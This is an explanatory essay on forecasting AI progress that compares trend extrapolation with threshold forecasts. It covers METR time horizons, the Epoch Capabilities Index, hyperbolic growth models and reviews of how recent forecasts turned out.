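# Forecasting AI progress by extrapolating trends or by anticipating thresholds

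## What trend forecasts and threshold forecasts each claim

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Some extrapolate trends by extending a measured series, such as test scores plotted against release dates, beyond its last data point. Others look for thresholds, which are levels of some quantity beyond which behaviour or consequences change in kind, so that one more gain matters far more than the gains before it. Many forecasts combine the two methods. Forecasters mainly disagree about how closely the coming years will resemble the measured past.

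To forecast when AI will be able to do most AI research, usually called AI research automation, a trend forecaster starts from a curve. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, tracks the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. That length has doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and if the trend continues, it will reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. A blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, instead uses the recent pace, about tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It gives a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, even though its author expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

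A threshold forecast typically describes a capability first and then gives a date for reaching it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has two such thresholds, though they are a developer's goals and not a neutral forecast. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first, an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to reach the second, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. People can disagree about whether a system fits such a description. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

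Neither method can date a milestone on its own. A curve of task lengths shows when AI will do most AI research only after someone decides what task length that corresponds to. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that METR has suggested substantial automation may require AI to handle tasks that take tens of hours, but the paper expresses doubt that the extrapolation will hold. A description of a threshold has no date until someone ties it to a curve. The AI Futures timelines model does this for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. METR points out that the result is fragile, because changing a single parameter, for how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes, moves the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

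### Three yardsticks

The measure in those forecasts is the time horizon. To build it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of more than a hundred tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. (Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.) An AI agent then attempts every task six times. The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

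P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and α sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

This number measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have success rates far from 50% on individual two-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third.

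METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR has openly acknowledged the first problem. METR also regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks, and METR (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, because the best models already solve most of it. The measurements therefore become unreliable at about the point where "tens of hours" begins, which makes it harder to use them to anticipate research automation.

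The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round part of this problem by pooling tests. A single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index combines 41 benchmarks, linking them through the models that have taken more than one. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed the idea from educational testing:

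expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

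The slope matters more than it may seem to. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The index leaves out anything about capability that can't be expressed as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really a single quantity, but treat it as one for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent at its speciality. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks.

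When the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a linear rise in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues extended the ECI's linear trend three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's forecast is also a plain extrapolation, but it is much slower, reaching one month in 2030. Most of the gap comes from the slope, since Ho and colleagues' trend implies a doubling every four or five months.

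Neither chart has the right shape, according to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, because no one has a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of "more capable". In the figures it uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If minutes of horizon were units of capability, that one version update would have added more capability than all AI progress before it, which is hard to believe. The ECI has a less obvious version of the same problem, because its even spacing comes from the choice of S-curve in the formula. "Linear" and "exponential" therefore describe a measure of AI, and a forecaster has to argue separately for what they imply about AI itself.

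Pretraining loss is older and simpler than either. A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss is the average of −log p over text held out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same information on another scale, and log-perplexity is another name for loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a common measure for AI developers. He thinks that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

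But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. The effect of this stage can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Outsiders also depend on developers for loss data, which Kaplan says developers rarely share.

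### Jumps and bends

A discontinuity is a single advance well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, ratings of chess programs rose fairly steadily until 2007, when they jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress. AI Impacts excludes cases where a quantity goes from zero to something, since the number of copies of any new invention does that when the first one is made.

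Measuring a discontinuity in months of progress requires a baseline trend, and choosing one takes judgement. If a new model scores seven ECI points above the trend line, the discontinuity is six months if the line was rising 14 points a year, but 14 months if it was rising six points a year.

Epoch AI's ECI scores illustrate a trend break, a lasting change in slope without a jump in level. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Non-reasoning models improved by six points a year. Pretraining loss has a sharper bend at a different date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) tested 13 OpenAI models on held-out text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and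 by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI stayed straight through those months and into the summer. Anyone who claims that "the trend has broken" therefore needs to name the measure.

A threshold forecast also needs to explain the data better than rival explanations do. In its work on whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI considers a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one breakpoint, and several curves that steepen continuously. These can look alike over the years already measured but give very different forecasts. A line with one breakpoint predicts that progress will continue at the new rate, while a steepening curve predicts that it will keep accelerating.

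### Where a threshold can lie

Some thresholds lie in the model, or at least in its scores. Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems absent in weaker models and present in stronger ones, with little in between. The two benchmarks in the table suggest that infrequent testing can create this appearance. A model series that gained 14 ECI points a year would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML. Someone who tested once a year could therefore see a leap on ARC-AGI even though ECI rose at a constant rate.

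Other thresholds lie in a model's effects. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one of them can reach the next island. Reliability may work like this for AI. METR thinks that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, so a rise from 60% to 90% could make no practical difference, while a further rise to 98% could matter a lot. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds usually produce a sudden gain in value. If a gun that fires at 500 metres a second were worth a hundred times more than a slightly slower one, gunmakers would spend heavily to reach that speed early, and the first such gun would cost nearly a hundred times more, so speed would jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts is also unconvinced that there is a threshold where machines overtake people, since people vary in skill and a machine's advantage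 varies from task to task.

A threshold can also lie in the system around the AI models, where it is often called a tipping point. For example, many trading firms might hand decisions to similar models. One mistaken sale has little effect if only a few firms do this, but if enough do, the sale lowers the price, which triggers sales by other models and lowers the price further. A failure that spreads in this way from one part of a connected system to others is a cascade, and if the whole market or network stops functioning, it is a system-wide failure. The models need not have improved beforehand. The system may have crossed a threshold in the number of firms using them or in the links between those firms, which capability curves don't measure.

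### Continuous does not mean slow

It is tempting to hear "no discontinuity" as "plenty of warning". This is a mistake, and simple growth models show why. Suppose that AI helps to improve AI, so that the speed of progress depends on the level x already reached:

dx/dt = k × x^p

The feedback exponent p determines whether self-improvement speeds up, holds steady or fades. At p = 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, each doubling is quicker and growth is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises with the level and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

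With p = 2, a starting level of 1 and k = 1/8, the level reaches 2 after four years, 4 after six years, 8 after seven and 16 after seven and a half. The formula goes to infinity at year eight, so in reality some limit must take over before then. The curve has no jumps, but a government that starts writing rules when the level reaches 8 and needs two years to write them will finish in year nine, a year too late. AI Impacts similarly concedes that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it if growth became fast enough. It would not strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

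Even ordinary exponential growth can be uncomfortably fast. A five-hour time horizon would reach 167 hours in about three years if it doubled every seven months, and in about 18 months if it grew tenfold a year. Conversely, the 2007 chess jump was a true discontinuity, but hardly anyone outside computer chess had to respond to it.

### The main positions

Forecasters who extend measured trends think the best guess for the next few years is that the recent trend will continue, until data show a bend. Those who favour hyperbolic trends reply that growth feeds on itself, so a linear or exponential extension will put the big changes too late. Other forecasters want to name thresholds in advance, each with a test and a planned response, because decision-makers need to know what to prepare for as well as when. Others think that decisive thresholds exist but that nobody can locate them beforehand.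 This is close to the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who has long debated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to arrive before any very powerful one. AI Impacts, whose historical survey found that large discontinuities are rare, sees no convincing argument that AI will be an exception but considers the question open.

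## The case for extending measured trends

Anyone who extends a trend needs a reason to think that it will continue. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives one that depends on how people develop technology, so it would apply to any valuable product. The argument has four steps:

1. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and they will make any change that greatly improves their product as soon as they find it.
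2. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first.
3. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be extremely valuable, and would change the economy almost as much.
4. By the time the most powerful systems arrive, weaker ones will therefore have already transformed the world.

The first step matters most, because a technology can leap forward if nobody was trying to improve it before. Christiano uses this to explain why humans are so much better at technology than chimpanzees. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things, so a few simple changes could make an enormous difference. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to a company that forgets to set up a sales department, then opens one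 and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. AI companies are already looking hard for whatever makes their products more useful, so they should leave few gains of this kind for later. Christiano isn't certain, and gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful without those intermediate stages.

To make the argument testable, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so even in the "slow" takeoff, the growth rate would be nearly seven times today's. History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them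 only before 3000 BC, when any estimate of output is very rough.

But smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee that the prediction will come true. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can replace human workers completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the economy almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so Christiano's prediction just about holds.

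If AI output instead quadruples every year, the prediction fails, because the economy grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which takes the total from 1.5 to 3. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. Fourfold growth is plausible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies at around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later, a 4.8-fold increase. Revenue is only a rough guide to output, and its growth may well slow long before AI matches human labour. Even so, someone could accept every trend line in AI and still expect Christiano's economic test to fail.

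### Gradual gains across ordinary work

If Christiano is right about how people improve AI, it should get better gradually at many kinds of work at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In what they call a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates climb gradually on tasks of all lengths.

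The researchers, most of them at MIT, started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. They kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, then had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The final data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with more than 60,000 ratings.

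Across all models, 60% of answers scored 7 or better. Raters considered 49.7% of the answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% of them better. The success rate fell surprisingly little with task length, by about 6.6 percentage points if a task took people ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software tasks, the slope was four times as steep, which would mean a fall of about 26 points from the same starting level.

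Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. If this pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. The calculation uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 60% to 70% raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.56 in 15 months. Another four and a half years at that rate would multiply the odds by nearly five, which gives a success rate of about 92%.

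Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to scale up at the recent rate and algorithmic progress may slow. They conclude that governments probably have several years to prepare, though people who do text-based work may find few tasks safe from automation.

This is good evidence that progress has been broad, but weaker evidence about long projects. Each example had to fit all the necessary information into about 150 words, and the models could answer in no more than 700. Work that normally takes days, with files to open and colleagues to consult, became a single written answer, which could make long tasks look easier than they are. Mertens and colleagues point out, however, that the word limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. They suspect the curve is flat because of the kind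 of work, since METR's software tasks are more deterministic.

The same data give a doubling time of only 2.7 months for the length of task that models can do. The doubling time is this short largely because success rates hardly fall as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

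### Calculating next year's time horizon

On METR's steeper curve, doubling times are more informative. If the time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

The best measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours. Forecasters could reasonably have used either the long-run doubling time of about seven months or a more recent one of about four:

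| Time from start | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 year | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 years | 54 hours | 320 hours |
| 3 years | 177 hours | 2,560 hours |

On the faster trend, the figure after three years is more than a year of full-time work.

Errors in the starting point matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. A plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the date of any milestone by about eight months on the slower trend and five months on the faster one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in a seven-month doubling time would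 change the one-year forecast from 16 hours to between 15 and 19. The true doubling time could be different if METR's strongest human testers worked on the hardest tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

It also matters whether each doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult 228 METR tasks were for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rises almost linearly with log time, so their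 result casts more doubt on the meaning of the gains of 2023 and 2024 than on that of more recent gains.

The table also applies only to tasks like METR's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker when a task needs judgement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

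### When will the curve bend?

No exponential can continue forever. A common objection to extending one is that it will turn into an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data might already show such a curve. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

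Ge and colleagues also suggested why growth might slow. In their model, a system's capability is the product of its base model's quality and its reasoning quality, each of which follows its own S-curve. Base model quality rose first, and when it levelled off, improvements in reasoning kept overall capability growing. If this is right, extending the exponential means betting that researchers will keep finding new techniques in time to replace the old ones.

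The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted curve could not level off much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the curve's ceiling.

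Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising the squared error in minutes. A 20% error on a 160-minute horizon counted 6,400 times as much as a 20% error on a two-minute horizon, so a few recent models largely determined the curve's shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, which gives every doubling the same weight.

A better fitting method would not have solved the deeper problem, though. The standard S-curve is:

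h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection point and k is the early growth rate. Well before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is approximately:

h(t) ≈ L × e^(−k × t₀) × e^(k × t)

This is an ordinary exponential. We can estimate k and the product L × e^(−k × t₀) from the early data, but not L and t₀ separately, so a low ceiling with an early inflection point looks just like a high ceiling with a late one. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below the exponential. Nobody could detect that gap in a series where the interval for a single model spans more than a factor of ten.

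Alexander replied to the S-curve objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He agrees that the curve will bend eventually, but asks why it should bend just when someone is analysing it. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. Alexander thinks people who predict a bend should explain what will cause it. For example, an engineer who understood ramjets could have worked out that they would reach their limit at around 3,500 kilometres an hour.

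For someone with no such explanation, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which is that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI rapidly automates AI research, has a similar rule of thumb: extend a trend about as far forward as it reaches back. One simple version of Lindy's Law gives the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least s more years:

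P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it about seven years old. The formula then gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The rule's reliability depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. METR's series goes back to 2019, so Kokotajlo's rule would allow a forecaster to extend it into the early 2030s. The faster trend that began in 2024 has lasted a little over two years, and the formula gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of ending within a year. Mertens and colleagues go well beyond the rule, using 15 months of progress to forecast more than four years ahead.

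Alexander chose examples in which people had predicted the end of a trend too soon, so they don't show how often trends end early. He also mentions the airspeed record, which did stop rising. And there are specific reasons to expect AI progress to slow, such as the cost of computing power. But his reply does establish that the S-curve objection needs one of these reasons and an estimate of when it will take effect, because knowing that all exponentials end is almost no help in forecasting next year.

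### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasters have now made enough predictions to check whether extending trends works in practice. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed his expectations for that year. He had thought a big expansion of reinforcement learning might push the time horizon to eight hours by then, well above the trend, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

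Greenblatt then forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from 25% to 15%. Projecting from GPT-5, a 170-day doubling time implied a horizon of just under five hours by February 2026, and a 135-day doubling time would have implied just under six. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, roughly twice the 135-day projection.

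In January 2026 Cotra started from a horizon of about five hours and noted that the long-run trend would give a bit less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. From there, even a seven-month doubling time would give about 32 hours by December. In March Cotra guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

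The Opus 4.6 figure is weak evidence by itself. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. The expected horizon would have been 6.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 7.7 hours with a four-month one, and both are inside METR's interval. Cotra also had a more direct reason to change the forecast. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

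The widest review comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Some of the forecasts and outcomes were:

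| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
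| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's prediction of a six-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was too low, but overall events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

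Epoch AI's review of 2025 also gives a more favourable picture. It covers 421 people surveyed around the start of that year. Most worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a set of machine-learning research problems. Their forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, was too high, at 88% against the best model's 80.9%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was much too low, at 62% against an actual score of 82%. Epoch AI thinks one likely reason is that respondents relied on a general impression that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

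Epoch AI found it most striking that forecasters underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was the reverse of an earlier tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters therefore don't have a constant bias to correct for.

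### Failed trends or timid forecasts?

Most of these misses seem to come from extrapolating too cautiously. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or revert to the old one, so his forecasts were often about halfway between the two. Greenblatt's 170 days was slower than the pace he had just measured, and Cotra's 24 hours was much closer to the 20 implied by the long-run trend than to the 40 implied by a four-month doubling time. Extending the recent trend without adjustment would have been more accurate than all three forecasts. Greenblatt's earlier miss also supports the trend, since he had considered a jump above it that didn't happen.

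Todd's second mistake was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%. When a score is low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is more like one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Forecasters who add percentage points will underestimate progress even if they have identified the right trend.

However, the right trend is easier to identify now than it was at the start of 2025. The faster trend then had only a few months of data behind it, and Kokotajlo's rule would have justified extending it by only a few more months. Averaging the two trends was a sensible response to that uncertainty, and the cautious forecasters would have looked wise if progress had slowed that year. The misses are also less independent than they look. All these forecasters faced the same acceleration, so anyone who gave weight to the older trend was going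 to be wrong in the same direction on several questions.

Some misses do count against extrapolation itself. Many of the survey respondents who got revenue wrong were extending a trend. They assumed growth of two to three times a year, and it was 4.8 times. The forecasts about mathematics failed in a different way. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class, which includes some of the hardest problems in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. He could have predicted from a curve of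 FrontierMath scores that the benchmark would soon be solved, but not how wide that gap was.

Even the faster straight line may be too slow. Todd admits that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up they now attribute to AI's contribution to research surprised them, although some of them co-wrote *AI 2027* and the group was already among the most aggressive forecasters. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. In November 2026, the whole group moved its forecast to 2027.

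## The case for hyperbolic trends

If AI helps to build better AI, extending last year's growth rate may be too cautious, because the rate should rise. Some forecasters therefore fit curves with a rising growth rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement over how much faster than exponentially the time horizon will grow as developers add computing power and improve their algorithms. Different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different forecasts.

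The simplest accelerating curve comes from this equation:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+e)

Here A is the level of technology, k sets the overall pace and e measures the strength of the feedback. The equation is the growth equation from the first section, with the feedback exponent p written as 1 + e. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × A^e, so growth is exponential when e is zero and hyperbolic when e is positive.

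For a level that starts at A₀ with an initial growth rate of g, the solution is:

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − e × g × t)^(−1/e)

When e is positive, the expression in brackets falls to zero at t = 1/(e × g), and A goes to infinity. A smaller positive e only delays that date.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at 10% a year, and that e is 0.5. The curve then goes to infinity at 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 years:

| Level | Year reached with exponential growth | Year reached with e = 0.5 | Length of the last doubling with e = 0.5 |
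| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 years |
| 4 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 4.1 years |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 2.9 years |
| 16 | 27.7 | 15.0 | 2.1 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, or about 71% as long here. Infinitely many doublings can therefore fit into 20 years, because the sum 5.9 + 4.1 + 2.9 + 2.1 + … never exceeds 20.

It is hard to estimate e from early data. After three years, the hyperbolic curve in this example is only 2.5% above the exponential. With e = 0.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 for the exponential, yet the curve still goes to infinity in year 100. Estimating e therefore requires a long series, and the longest ones describe human history.

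### Population and world output

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. The growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population, so e was about 1, and the curve went to infinity in late 2026. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

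The formula gave fairly accurate population figures until about 1993, but by November 2025 it implied nearly 180 billion people when the true figure was just over 8 billion. Its implied growth rate was wrong much earlier. With e = 1, the growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, so it should have passed 2.1% in about 1980 and reached 3% in the early 1990s. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and was already falling by then. Someone comparing growth rates instead of population totals could have spotted the break more than a decade earlier.

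Hyperbolic growth ended because people chose to have fewer children. Until then, more people had meant more new ideas, and better technology had allowed the world to support more people. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth broke this loop, and that AI could restore it by letting money buy machines that do research.

World output may be a better measure than population, because rich societies can invest in research even if they have few children. David Roodman studied world output for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Standard growth models often assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy is. Roodman instead let the economy invest in technology as it invests in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. If it doubles all four over a generation,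 output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each yields twice as much. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units to each of the four instead of one. Each rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

Roodman fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, with random shocks to allow for events such as the Black Death. He estimated e at about 0.55, close to the value in the table above. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, since innovations take time to spread and resources can run out. In one of his simulations, rapid growth exhausts natural resources and output collapses. He interprets the projection of infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable and that another economic explosion is possible, most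 plausibly through AI.

He also tested the curve by fitting it to the data before each observation and checking where that observation fell in the range of simulated outcomes. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied. The four figures since 1990 were all low, so recent growth has been slower than the trend implied. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* shows the same slowdown. The doubling of world output that ended in 1860 took 100 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but the next took 20 and the one after that was slower still.

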